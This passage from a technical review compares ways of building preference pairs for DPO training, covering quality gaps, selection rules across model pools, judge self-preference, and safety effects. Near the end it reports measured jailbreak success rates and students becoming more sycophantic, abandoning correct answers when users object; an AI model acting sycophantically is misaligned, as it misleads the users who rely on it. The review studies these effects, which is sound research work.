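The team suspected that the new pool was too good. If most candidates are strong, the best response to a prompt is only slightly better than the one it is paired with. The team included responses from weaker models in every set of candidates and always rejected the lowest-scoring response. Both changes lowered the quality of the rejected responses.

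As an invented example, suppose four strong models write responses that score 4.75, 4.50, 4.50 and 4.25. Pairing the best response with a random one of the others gives an average score gap of 0.33. Replacing the lowest-scoring response with a weak model's response that scores 2.50 raises the average gap to 0.92. Always rejecting the worst response then raises it to 2.25, although the chosen response is the same in all three cases.

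The next table shows results for a 7B student on nine benchmarks. The second column is the average without AlpacaEval 2, because scores on that benchmark are so sensitive to preference data.

| Preference data | Average | Without AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2 | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before DPO) | 51.9 | 55.4 | 23.8 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 |
| OLMo 2 judged data | 55.5 | 58.1 | 35.2 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 |
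| New pool and judge | 55.4 | 56.4 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| New pool and judge, weak models added | 56.3 | 57.8 | 44.4 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 |
| The same, worst response rejected | 57.4 | 58.7 | 47.0 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 | 59.0 | 46.1 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 |
| Improved judged data plus Qwen3 pairs | 60.4 | 61.7 | 49.8 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 |

The old data and the upgraded pool tied overall. The upgrade added 12.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered the average of the other eight benchmarks by 1.7.

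Adding weak models and rejecting the worst response then raised the overall average by 0.9 and 1.1 points. Chance would typically move a nine-benchmark average by only about a quarter of a point, based on the variation between repeated tests that *Olmo 3* reports for each benchmark. Both gains are therefore probably more than testing noise, although training the same model twice can add further variation.

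These results support the team's explanation but don't fully prove it. The upgrade changed the judge and the pool together, so GPT-4.1's preferences may partly explain the disappointing initial results. But both later changes helped, even though neither was designed to improve the chosen responses.

A strong chosen model can therefore help where a uniformly strong pool does not. Qwen3 32B is much stronger than this student, and preferring its responses worked well because the 0.6B model's responses were so much worse. The upgraded pool probably had too few bad responses to reject, so removing its strongest models would have been the wrong remedy. What counts as a bad response also changes over time, and a pool can lose its natural spread of quality as developers replace its older models.

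The best data combined both kinds of pairs. The Qwen3 pairs were much better for MATH, while the judged pairs lowered IFEval scores less, and the combination kept most of both advantages. Its overall lead over the Qwen3 pairs alone warrants some caution, because about two thirds of it comes from BIG-Bench Hard. The combination scored 66.9 on that benchmark, more than 13 points above what either kind of data achieved separately.

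In a July 2026 retrospective, Geng and Lambert describe the same fix for Olmo 3's preference training. It was to make sure the judged pool included responses from weak models, reject the worst response, and add pairs with one response from a large model and one from a small model.

### Does a wider gap keep helping?

The best gap seems to depend on the subject. Stronger chosen models kept improving Lee and colleagues' student model in science and coding, but barely in mathematics. Even their smallest gap between chosen and rejected models was about a full point on most of the qualities the judge scored, so the mathematics result resembles the plateau with Qwen 2.5. An average over many benchmarks can therefore level off while scores in some subjects are still improving.

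Lee and colleagues also found that the student did slightly better when the rejected solution was incorrect. It scored 57.3 or 57.1 on science and engineering questions, depending on whether the chosen solution was correct, compared with 56.7 or 56.6 when the rejected solution was correct. These small differences fit the idea that pushing a student away from good responses wastes some of the training.

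The gap also varies from prompt to prompt within a dataset, because a weak model sometimes does well and a strong one sometimes fails. Lee and colleagues had a judge score pairs from s1-32B and s1-3B, then trained only on those with the largest gaps. Training on about 5,000 such pairs matched or beat training on the full set of 16,500. The most reliable criterion was how much better the steps followed from one another in the chosen solution than in the rejected one. A developer can therefore widen the gap without changing either model by dropping the pairs with small gaps, although this again requires a judge.

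The gap can also vary by subject. The Olmo 3 team found that adding more coding prompts lowered the student's coding scores, and concluded that a prompt's subject does not reliably indicate what the student will learn from the difference between two responses to it.

More data does not always help either. When the Olmo 3 student was trained on pairs of responses from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, its scores on AlpacaEval and a logic puzzle test peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then stalled or fell, while its AIME 2024 score was still rising. The team therefore tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate.

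The difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses often grows with the distance between the models. In one fifth of the Olmo 3 team's unfiltered Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, and in one fifth of the judged pairs it was at least 538 tokens longer. Students trained on such data became wordy, so the team removed chat and multi-turn pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. This lowered scores on mathematics tests, where longer answers help, but the team preferred the resulting model in informal use. After reinforcement learning, the 7B student that had started with shorter answers also performed better.

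The Olmo 3 results conflict with those of Curci and colleagues, who also paired Qwen3 32B with 0.6B but found that judged data from many models worked much better. Students trained on pairs from just two models favored the chosen response in a larger share of their training pairs, about 27% higher than with the judged data, but their benchmark scores were lower. They evidently learned something that distinguished the two models' responses but was of little use elsewhere.

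Length alone probably does not explain the difference, since Curci and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each response's shift by its length. The students may also matter, because theirs were mostly older or smaller than the Olmo 3 student and none had comparable prior training. No experiment has yet trained both groups of students on the same pairs, so it is unclear why a gap this wide helped one group so much more than the other.

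## Does mixing model families help?

Mixing families seems to help a good deal when the pairs will train a reward model. The evidence that it helps with DPO is much weaker. In the largest comparison so far, pairs from two Qwen3 models gave a better average on the main set of prompts than any rule for choosing pairs from a pool of 30 models. No published experiment appears to vary the number of families while keeping the quality of the responses fixed.

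### Nine ways to choose two responses

Melikidze and colleagues collected responses to the UltraFeedback prompts from 30 open-weight models in 12 families, ranging from a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to DeepSeek V3 with 671 billion. They built nine preference datasets from these responses, each with a different rule for picking two of the 30 responses to a prompt. They used the same prompts and the same student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, for all nine.

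Four of the rules are fixed in advance:

- **Random:** Take any two responses and let a judge decide which is better.
- **UltraFeedback's rule:** Pair the best of four random responses with one of the other three.
- **Best against worst:** Have the judge score all 30 responses and pair the highest scorer with the lowest.
- **Qwen pair:** Always prefer Qwen3 32B's response to Qwen3 0.6B's, with no judge.

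The other five use twenty small neural networks to predict each response's score, and the spread of their predictions gives a plausible range. After every 64 prompts, new labels from the judge improve the predictions.

Three of these rules come from research on "dueling bandits", the problem of finding the best option by comparing two at a time. InfoMax picks the two responses whose comparison is hardest to predict. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random score for every response from its plausible range and picks the response with the highest score, then draws again to pick a second. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the response most likely to beat it.

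Melikidze and colleagues designed the last two rules to produce a wide quality gap. DRTS draws random scores as DTS does, but takes the highest scorer from one draw and the lowest from the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the widest gap possible within the plausible ranges. Both require judging only two responses per prompt instead of 30, although all 30 models must still write their responses first.

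The table orders the rules by quality gap, measured with the judge's 1-to-5 scores. A gain of 0.01 is one percentage point. The DPO gain is the average over GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. The last column shows how much training on the same pairs improved a reward model on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models recognize better responses.

| Rule | Mean chosen score | Quality gap | DPO gain | DPO gain without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward-model gain |
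|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.013 | +0.230 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.019 | +0.224 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 4.75 | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.025 | +0.287 |
| Random | 4.52 | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.036 | +0.278 |
| Qwen pair | 4.55 | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.077 | +0.100 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.067 | +0.339 |
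| DRTS | 4.75 | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.083 | +0.312 |
| Best against worst | 4.93 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.052 | +0.318 |

### The quality gap explains most of the DPO results

Every rule with a gap below 1 point gained less than 0.05 with DPO, and every rule with a gap above 1.6 gained more than 0.11. Widening the gap beyond 1.6 did not increase the gain further. Geng and colleagues had found a similar plateau with their Qwen 2.5 pairs, though they used a different judge.

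DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as intended. Their chosen responses score higher than those of any other rule except best against worst, but so do their rejected ones, and the student learned almost nothing from the pairs. Pan and colleagues' finding that chosen quality matters most therefore does not extend to pairs in which both responses are nearly perfect.

The most useful comparison here is between random selection, which draws on 12 families, and the Qwen pair, which draws on one. Their chosen responses are about equally good, yet the Qwen pair gained three times as much. Random selection's gap was 0.67 points narrower, and any benefit from the extra families did not make up for that.

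This doesn't show that extra families are useless, because the Qwen pair differs from random selection in more than the number of families. The number of models and the quality gap also differ, and the labels come from model size instead of a judge. A fair test would compare pairs from several sizes of one family with pairs from several families, using the same quality gap and labelling method for both. Melikidze and colleagues did not run this test.

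The Qwen pair's lead over DRTS is also limited to one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where the Qwen pair gained 0.316 and DRTS gained 0.259. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS was level or slightly ahead. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 58% of the Qwen pair's total gain over the untrained student.

The results also vary by chance. Five repeat runs of DRTS averaged +0.114, below the +0.127 in the table, so the exact order of the top four rules means little. The gap between those four and the rest is far too large to be due to chance.

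Pairing the best response with the worst gives the widest gap and the best chosen responses, but it came last of the four, and the student's IFEval score fell below its starting point. He et al. found a similar pattern on their 0-to-9 scale. Training on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 beat training on pairs with a gap of 1 by an average of 1.29 points, and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.42. They suggest that very easy comparisons lead to overfitting.

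### A reward model needs more variety

The results reverse when the same pairs train a reward model. The Qwen pair produced by far the worst one, which gained 0.100 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.278 for random selection. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other sets of prompts, and the Qwen pair came last each time. Across all four sets, it never gained more than 0.153, and no other selection rule gained less than 0.184.

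The quality gap cannot explain this. InfoMax has a gap of only 0.51 and relatively poor chosen responses, yet its reward model did almost as well as the best ones. The eight better rules all draw on many models and use a judge's labels.

The number of models probably matters more than the mix of families. A reward model trained only on responses from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B can get nearly every training pair right by learning to recognize which model wrote each response. That helps little when comparing responses from two other models. A DPO student, however, can benefit from the same shortcut, since writing more like Qwen3 32B and less like Qwen3 0.6B usually improves its answers.

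Again, the experiment does not separate the effect of mixing families from the effect of using many models. Eight of the 30 models are from the Qwen family, and a pool of just those eight might have been varied enough.

DeltaUCB had the best reward-model result, +0.339, but averaged only +0.282 in five repeat runs. DRTS averaged +0.277 in those runs, and neither rule did better than random selection. The team had tuned the two rules separately for DPO and for reward models, and different settings may explain part of the drop. Choosing pairs cleverly may therefore add little to a reward model once the pool is varied.

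A high score on RewardBench 2 also doesn't guarantee that a reward model is useful for labelling. In early experiments, Melikidze and colleagues labelled pairs with a Skywork reward model that scored 0.839 on the benchmark, above their own judge's 0.744. The students they trained on its labels were significantly worse.

### The advantage depends on the training loss

The Qwen pair's lead also disappears when the student trains with a different loss. IPO, one alternative to DPO, trains the student toward a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected responses and penalizes it for overshooting that margin. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses. The table shows the average gain on the same four benchmarks.

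| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | +0.036 | +0.135 | +0.181 |
| Best against worst | +0.111 | +0.151 | +0.148 |
| Qwen pair | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

Melikidze and colleagues describe this as a significant drop for the Qwen pair and attribute it to a lack of diversity. The pair's gain did fall with IPO, from 0.137 to 0.098, but it rose slightly with SimPO. The pair still went from first of these six to last with SimPO, because the other rules improved much more.

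Much of the change again comes from AlpacaEval 2. With IPO, random selection gained 0.415 on that benchmark but lost 0.099 on IFEval. Without AlpacaEval 2, the Qwen pair beat random selection under IPO (0.040 against 0.027) and trailed it slightly under SimPO (0.049 against 0.057). Using the Qwen pair was also the only one of the nine rules that improved IFEval under SimPO.

The Qwen pair's main weakness was on TruthfulQA, where its gain fell from 0.130 with DPO to 0.025 with IPO and 0.065 with SimPO. DRTS kept most of its gain there and stayed ahead of the Qwen pair whether or not AlpacaEval 2 is counted. A varied pool with a wide gap therefore looks safer for a developer who has not chosen a loss function.

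A varied pool does not by itself prevent bad results, however. InfoMax chose its pairs from the same 30 models, and the student's GSM8K score fell from 0.758 to almost zero when it trained on those pairs with IPO. Melikidze and colleagues also tuned the settings for each loss on the original UltraFeedback pairs, which come from a mixed pool, so the settings may have suited mixed data better than pairs from two models.

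To support their explanation, they point to an analysis of which models each rule selected. Random selection used all 30 about equally, DTS and MaxMinLCB favored recent large models, and InfoMax favored small older ones, whose quality varies unpredictably. DRTS and DeltaUCB selected much the same models as best against worst. The analysis counts models and averages their scores but does not measure how varied the responses are, so it is consistent with the diversity explanation but does not test it.

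### Thirty models or ten

In one experiment, Melikidze and colleagues applied DRTS to the full pool and to three smaller ones, then trained the student with DPO.

| Pool | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 models | +0.060 | +0.019 | +0.129 | +0.240 | +0.112 |
| 15 largest | +0.011 | −0.001 | −0.003 | +0.059 | +0.017 |
| 15 smallest | +0.050 | +0.036 | +0.100 | +0.105 | +0.073 |
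| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.070 | +0.025 | +0.114 | +0.152 | +0.090 |

They conclude that diversity matters more than the size of the pool. That is right if "diversity" means a spread of quality, but the experiment provides little evidence that diversity of families helps. The 15 largest models come from eight developers and the 15 smallest from seven. The pool of the largest models gained almost nothing despite its extra developer, presumably because all its models write good responses and DRTS could not find bad ones to reject. The Olmo 3 team had the same problem when it upgraded its pool.

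Ten models did as well as 30 on the three benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2. A developer could save most of the cost of generating responses by keeping only the strongest and weakest models in the pool. The Qwen pair uses just one strong model and one weak one, and it performed no worse, at least under DPO.

### Why two writers make the label easy to guess

There is still a good theoretical reason to want more than two models. Curci and colleagues work out how reliably a style cue, such as bullet points, gives away the label. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's responses that have it and $p_r$ the share of the rejected model's. Someone who sees only this feature, and guesses when both responses have it or neither does, will identify the chosen response with accuracy

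$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the chosen model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the rejected model in 20%, the accuracy is 80%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change that.

In a larger pool, the average of $p_c - p_r$ over all pairs replaces the fixed difference, and the accuracy falls to 50% if the differences cancel. For that to happen, the better models can't all share the habit, and the differences also have to cancel within each subject. If one model always wins in mathematics and another always wins in coding, their habits still predict the label in each subject, even if the differences cancel overall.

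Curci and colleagues tested how easy the label is to guess in practice. They described responses to GSM8K problems by 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, and left out length. With these features, a simple classifier ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

Pairs that are easy to guess are not always bad training data. Curci and colleagues got poor results when they preferred Qwen3 32B's responses over Qwen3 0.6B's, but the same pairing gave Melikidze and colleagues their best DPO results. The length correction in Curci and colleagues' loss probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the pairing still helped with SimPO, which also corrects for length.

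### Nine models without a judge

Curci and colleagues also came closest to directly testing a more varied pool. They sorted nine models from several families into three tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and MBPP, a coding test. For each prompt, they drew two tiers and one model from each, then labeled the higher-tier model's response as preferred without using a judge. The table shows the average gain over seven benchmarks, in percentage points, for this varied pool, for single pairs of models, and for the original judged data.

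| Student | Average single pair | Nine models, no judge | Judged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Three of the four students did better with nine models than with the average single pair, which is modest support for variety. The comparison did not hold the quality of the responses or the width of the gap constant, so either could account for the improvement. The average single pair is also easy to beat because it includes some bad choices. Qwen3 4B over Qwen3 0.6B alone gave Gemma2-2B-IT a gain of 1.64, not far below the 2.00 from nine models.

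The improvement is also uneven. With nine models, Qwen1.5-4B-Chat gained 9.11 points on IFEval but only 0.54 on average across all seven benchmarks, so it lost an average of about 0.9 points on the other six. IFEval was also one of the three tests used to determine which models counted as better. Curci and colleagues argue convincingly that using IFEval this way leaks no test questions into the training data, but it may still have biased the pairs toward instruction-following.

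All four students gained much more from the judged data. Adding models seems to recover only part of what a developer loses by dropping the judge.

### Variety by other means

Other experiments with variety also change something else. The earliest, in *Tulu 3* (2024), built larger datasets by reusing the same 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts with more response pairs for each. Scores on several benchmarks fell slightly, while adding new prompts helped. However, the experiment did not vary the number of models.

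Another way to get variety is to make a single model write less predictably. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, sampled four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained the same model on the best and worst. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model pick unlikely words more often, lowered both the responses' reward scores and the student's results. Asking the model for different responses was worse still, and the student's length-controlled win rate fell from 24.4% before training to 21.4%.

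Li and Khashabi conclude that variety does not help if it comes from bad responses. Similarly, when they picked subsets of UltraFeedback pairs, choosing the pairs with the highest combined reward scores worked better than choosing those whose two responses were least alike, except when they kept half the dataset.

*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) varies the number of models, but the models compete with one another during training. On MATH, pools of four, six and eight models scored 0.875, 0.880 and 0.865. All three beat a single model, but there was no sign that adding models beyond four kept helping.

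He et al. kept the same 17 models throughout but varied the scores and sources of the pairs. Wang et al. used six similarly sized models from three families, but for safety training, where mixed sources can do harm.

### When the judge has relatives in the pool

Mixing families adds a risk if the judge belongs to one of them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favor student models trained on responses from the judge itself or a related model.

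They fine-tuned students on responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had the same three models judge the students against one another. For each pair of students, they calculated how far each student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeded its average win rate across both teachers as judges. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, its average is 50%, and the 10-point excess is 20% of that average. The leakage score is the mean of the two students' percentages.

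For a Mistral 7B student and the GPT-4o and Gemini teachers, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher:

| Relation of judge to teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's responses | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect is not universal. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 the score was close to zero, even when each judged its own student.

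These figures measure how much judges favor students, and Li and colleagues did not test how a judge labels responses from a pool. But the students' responses carry only a copy of the teacher's style, so a judge probably favors responses from models in its own family at least as much. In a mixed pool, this favoritism biases the labels. When a model from the judge's family and a model from another family write equally good responses, the judge is more likely to choose the response from its own family, and the model trained on these labels learns that family's style along with whatever makes responses better. In a pool from a single family, either all the candidates are related to the judge or none are, so the bias largely cancels.

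Melikidze and colleagues' pool has this problem, because the judge is Qwen3 235B and eight of the 30 models, including the judge itself, are Qwen models. Random selection would pair a Qwen model with a non-Qwen model about 40% of the time. A leakage score of 8.9% means that the judge's relatives win roughly 54 or 55 of 100 comparisons between equally good responses, instead of 50. A bias of that size would flip fewer than 2% of all labels under random selection. That is much less than the ordinary error rate of such labels, but these errors would all favor Qwen models. They would matter more under a rule such as DTS, which mostly compares responses of nearly equal quality, than under one that selects responses far apart in quality.

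A student can also pick up a judge's preferences from its labels alone. Li and colleagues trained students with DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o or Gemini, and each judge then favored the student trained on its labels. The leakage score, which measures this favoritism, was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for SFT on the judge's own responses. So if the same model labels the training pairs and grades the finished student, the grade will be slightly too high.

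Style accounts for much of the favoritism. When another model rewrote the students' responses to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' responses, so the favoritism does not seem to depend on recognizing them. Telling a judge to be impartial did not help, but correcting its scores with a separate set of examples cut one measure of the bias from 17.8 to 7.3. It is simpler to use a judge from a family that has no model in the pool.

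## Why can mixing models weaken safety training?

Most of the comparisons so far graded students on how well they answer ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues also measured how often students complied with harmful requests, and the source of the preference data affected this far more. Students trained on their own responses were the safest. Students trained to prefer a stronger model's responses over their own gave fully harmful answers to more than half of the test requests on average. Wang and colleagues attribute this to mixing models, but their results suggest that a larger cause is labelling responses by source without checking which is safer.

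### Seven ways to make 10,000 pairs

Wang and colleagues used six pretrained students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each student first went through SFT on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset in which people compared the responses. The researchers then trained the students with DPO on response pairs for 10,000 prompts, comparing seven ways of making the pairs. They ran this comparison on UltraFeedback prompts to test general ability and on SafeRLHF prompts to test safety.

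On five general benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, no student's average varied by more than 2 points across the seven datasets. Pairs from the student alone did as well as pairs from a pool of 11 models. The paper's tables do not support the claim in its abstract that data from several models improves general performance.

The one exception was TruthfulQA, where training the student to prefer GPT-4o's responses over its own gave scores 4 to 11 points higher than training on pairs of its own responses. The mixed pools brought no such gain. Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, whose scores barely change with preference training, so the flat averages are weak evidence about chat quality.

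The researchers tested safety with the first 100 prompts of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 (least harmful) to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the attack success rate for two students and the mean across all six.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Basis of the label | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
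| Student's best | Student's worst | Reward model | 16% | 3% | 14% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | Reward model | 30% | 5% | 22% |
| SafeRLHF's chosen | SafeRLHF's rejected | Human judgment | 27% | 25% | 26% |
| Best from 6 similar-sized models | Worst from the same 6 | Reward model | 26% | 17% | 28% |
| GPT-4o's | Student's | Source | 56% | 52% | 54% |
| Larger model's | Student's | Source | 50% | 62% | 55% |
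| SafeRLHF's chosen | Student's | Source | 64% | 56% | 57% |

For every student, each of the three source-labelled datasets gave a worse result than any of the other four. Taking the chosen responses from a larger model in the student's own family was no better than taking them from GPT-4o. This makes sense because the students had learned their style from the SFT data and probably wrote quite differently from their developers' finished chat models.

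The advantage of the student's own responses over the judged pools is less certain. With 100 prompts, a rate near 25% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference between 16% and 26% for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. Still, all six students had the lowest rate with their own responses, which were also safest when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, another safety dataset.

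The ranking also depends on the measure. The researchers report a cruder score, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of typical refusal phrases. By that score, the pool of 11 models was the safest source, or tied for safest, for every student. The average attack success rate was 36% with the pool and 54% with the student's own responses. GPT-4o's grades are probably more reliable, since a phrase list misses refusals in unusual wording. For one Mistral student, the attack success rate was 89% by the phrase list and 3% by GPT-4o's grades. But GPT-4o was the only judge, and no humans checked its grades.

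The paper does not report the students' attack success rate before DPO, so it is unclear whether the source-labelled data made them less safe or failed to make them safer.

### Learning who wrote the response

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared two of the datasets. In one, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the student wrote the rejected ones. In the other, the student wrote both, and its best response was chosen over its worst. The researchers trained a linear classifier, which scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o data, the classifier scored the chosen responses close to 1 and the rejected ones close to 0, with almost no overlap. On the student's own pairs, the two sets of scores overlapped considerably.

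The DPO loss behaved similarly. With GPT-4o's responses, it dropped almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there, while with the student's own pairs it remained fairly high and fell slowly.

The researchers conclude that the student had found a shortcut. DPO rewards the student for separating chosen from rejected responses, and the student can do that by writing more like GPT-4o and less like itself, without learning what makes a response safe. This is similar to the earlier example of style against correctness. DPO makes the problem worse by giving less weight to pairs that the student already separates. At a loss of 0.01, a pair has about a fiftieth of its starting weight, so the student learns almost nothing more from it about refusing harmful requests.

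This may also explain why the same design did no obvious damage on ordinary prompts. Sounding more like GPT-4o often makes an ordinary answer a little better, but it doesn't determine whether a response helps with a harmful request.

Wang and colleagues then plotted the classifier's loss against the attack success rate for all six students. Students trained on pairs that were very easy to separate had poor safety. The safest students had trained on moderately separable pairs, and those trained on pairs that were hard to separate were less safe, presumably because the chosen and rejected responses differed little in safety.

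The plot gives no threshold that a developer could apply to new data, and it shows only a correlation. The most separable datasets include the ones that nobody judged for safety, so separability could be a by-product of bad labelling rather than the cause of the harm.

The researchers also tried to remove the cue. They started from the dataset with SafeRLHF's chosen responses over the student's own and made three changes, one at a time:

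| Change to the data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Matched the average length of chosen and rejected responses | 49% |
| Removed role labels, list symbols and other formatting debris | 60% |
| Kept only pairs that GPT-4 rated equally relevant to the prompt | 53% |

None of these changes helped. The standard error is about 5 points per rate, so even the rise to 60% may be noise. Each change left the other cues in place, so a classifier could probably still have told the two writers apart. Rerunning the classifier on the altered data would have shown whether the changes removed the shortcut. It is still unclear which features the students used.

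### Is it the mixing or the labels?

Mixing itself does not seem to be the main problem, because a pool of 11 models did less harm on average than a pool of six. The attack success rate was lower with the larger pool for four of the six students. SafeRLHF's own pairs also come from several models, and they did about as well as the judged pools.

In the most telling comparison, Wang and colleagues kept SafeRLHF's chosen responses but replaced its rejected responses with the student's own. The attack success rate rose by 27 to 37 points for every student, which poor chosen responses can't explain because they were the same in both cases. But the replacement changed two things at once, since the student now wrote one response in every pair and no person had compared the two responses. The variant in which a reward model ranks GPT-4o's response against the student's would have separated these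 effects, but it is missing from the paper's results tables.

An invented example shows why source labels could do so much damage. Suppose that a student already responds safely to 70% of harmful prompts and GPT-4o to 90%, independently of each other. If GPT-4o's response is always the chosen one, the pairs look like this:

- In 27%, a safe response beats an unsafe one, which is the intended lesson.
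- In 63%, both responses are safe, and training pushes the student away from its own safe response.
- In 7%, an unsafe response beats a safe one.
- In 3%, both are unsafe.

If the student writes four independent responses to each prompt and an accurate reward model picks the safest and the least safe, about 75% of the pairs will contrast a safe response with an unsafe one, and none will be labeled backwards. The 75% figure is optimistic because a student's responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. Using a reward model to judge responses pooled from several models has the same advantage over labeling them by source.

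*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) directly compared the two kinds of label, though for general chat rather than safety. It paired a response from Gemma-2-9B with one from Mistral-7B for each UltraFeedback prompt. In one dataset a reward model labelled the pairs, and in the other Gemma's response was always chosen because Gemma is the stronger model. Both datasets contained the same responses, and only about 30% of the labels differed.

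| Student | Before DPO | Reward-model labels | Source labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 14.2 | 20.0 | 10.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 12.6 | 14.1 | 13.3 |

These are length-controlled win rates. Source labels left the Llama 3.2 student worse than it began, while the difference for the Llama 2 student was small. On ArenaHard, however, the Llama 3.2 student scored slightly higher with source labels, at 14.9 against 13.6.

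The students trained on source labels picked up Gemma's stylistic habits, such as using more emojis. GPT-4o-mini listed the main ways the Llama 3.2 student's answers had changed. With reward-model labels, 34% of the changes were real improvements, compared with 23% with source labels. So the problem is probably not specific to safety. Wang and colleagues may have seen it only in safety because their general benchmarks were insensitive.

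Mixing itself may still hurt results. The Llama 3.2 student reached 24.6 when both responses came from Gemma and a reward model ranked them, compared with 20.0 for the Gemma and Mistral mixture. However, the Gemma-only pairs were the best and worst of five samples, while the mixture used one sample from each model.

### Source labels without the student's own responses

Labelling by source does not always lead to the very poor results Wang and colleagues found. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on either their size-labelled pairs or the judged Tülu 3 data, then ran six safety tests on each resulting model. Three tests measure whether the student refuses plainly unsafe requests. The other three measure whether it resists jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Higher scores are better.

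| Preference data | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before DPO) | 96.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | 85.5 |

All four datasets made the student less safe overall, almost entirely by weakening its resistance to jailbreaks. The judged pool, which included much stronger models, did more damage than two of the three size-labelled pairs. Either of two differences could explain why these datasets did less damage than Wang and colleagues' worst ones. Size labels here never marked the student's own response as rejected, and both responses in a size-labelled pair came from the same model family.

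Geng and colleagues suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all four datasets share, bring out few useful differences in safety. They add that the worst dataset prefers responses from Qwen 2.5 3B, which is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model it is paired with (it scores 57.6 for resistance, against 71.1), so the training favors the less safe model. This doesn't explain the Llama result. Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model (80.5 against 74.4), yet the student still lost 8 points when trained to prefer the 3B model's responses.

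Blank and colleagues found a clearer advantage for judged data when they measured sycophantic agreement, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. About half of Olmo 3's preference data is judged responses from a pool of 23 models, and the other half is pairs that prefer a Qwen3 32B response to a Qwen3 0.6B response. Training on the judged half alone raised sycophantic agreement less than half as much as training on the full dataset, while training on the Qwen3 half alone raised it more than the full dataset did. The official Tülu 3 model, trained only on judged data, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO.

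One proposed explanation is that a varied pool dilutes the habits of any single model. A judge still tends to pick responses from larger models, which are often more sycophantic, so some sycophancy gets through. Filtering out up to 60,000 examples that a detection method had flagged had only a weak effect, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

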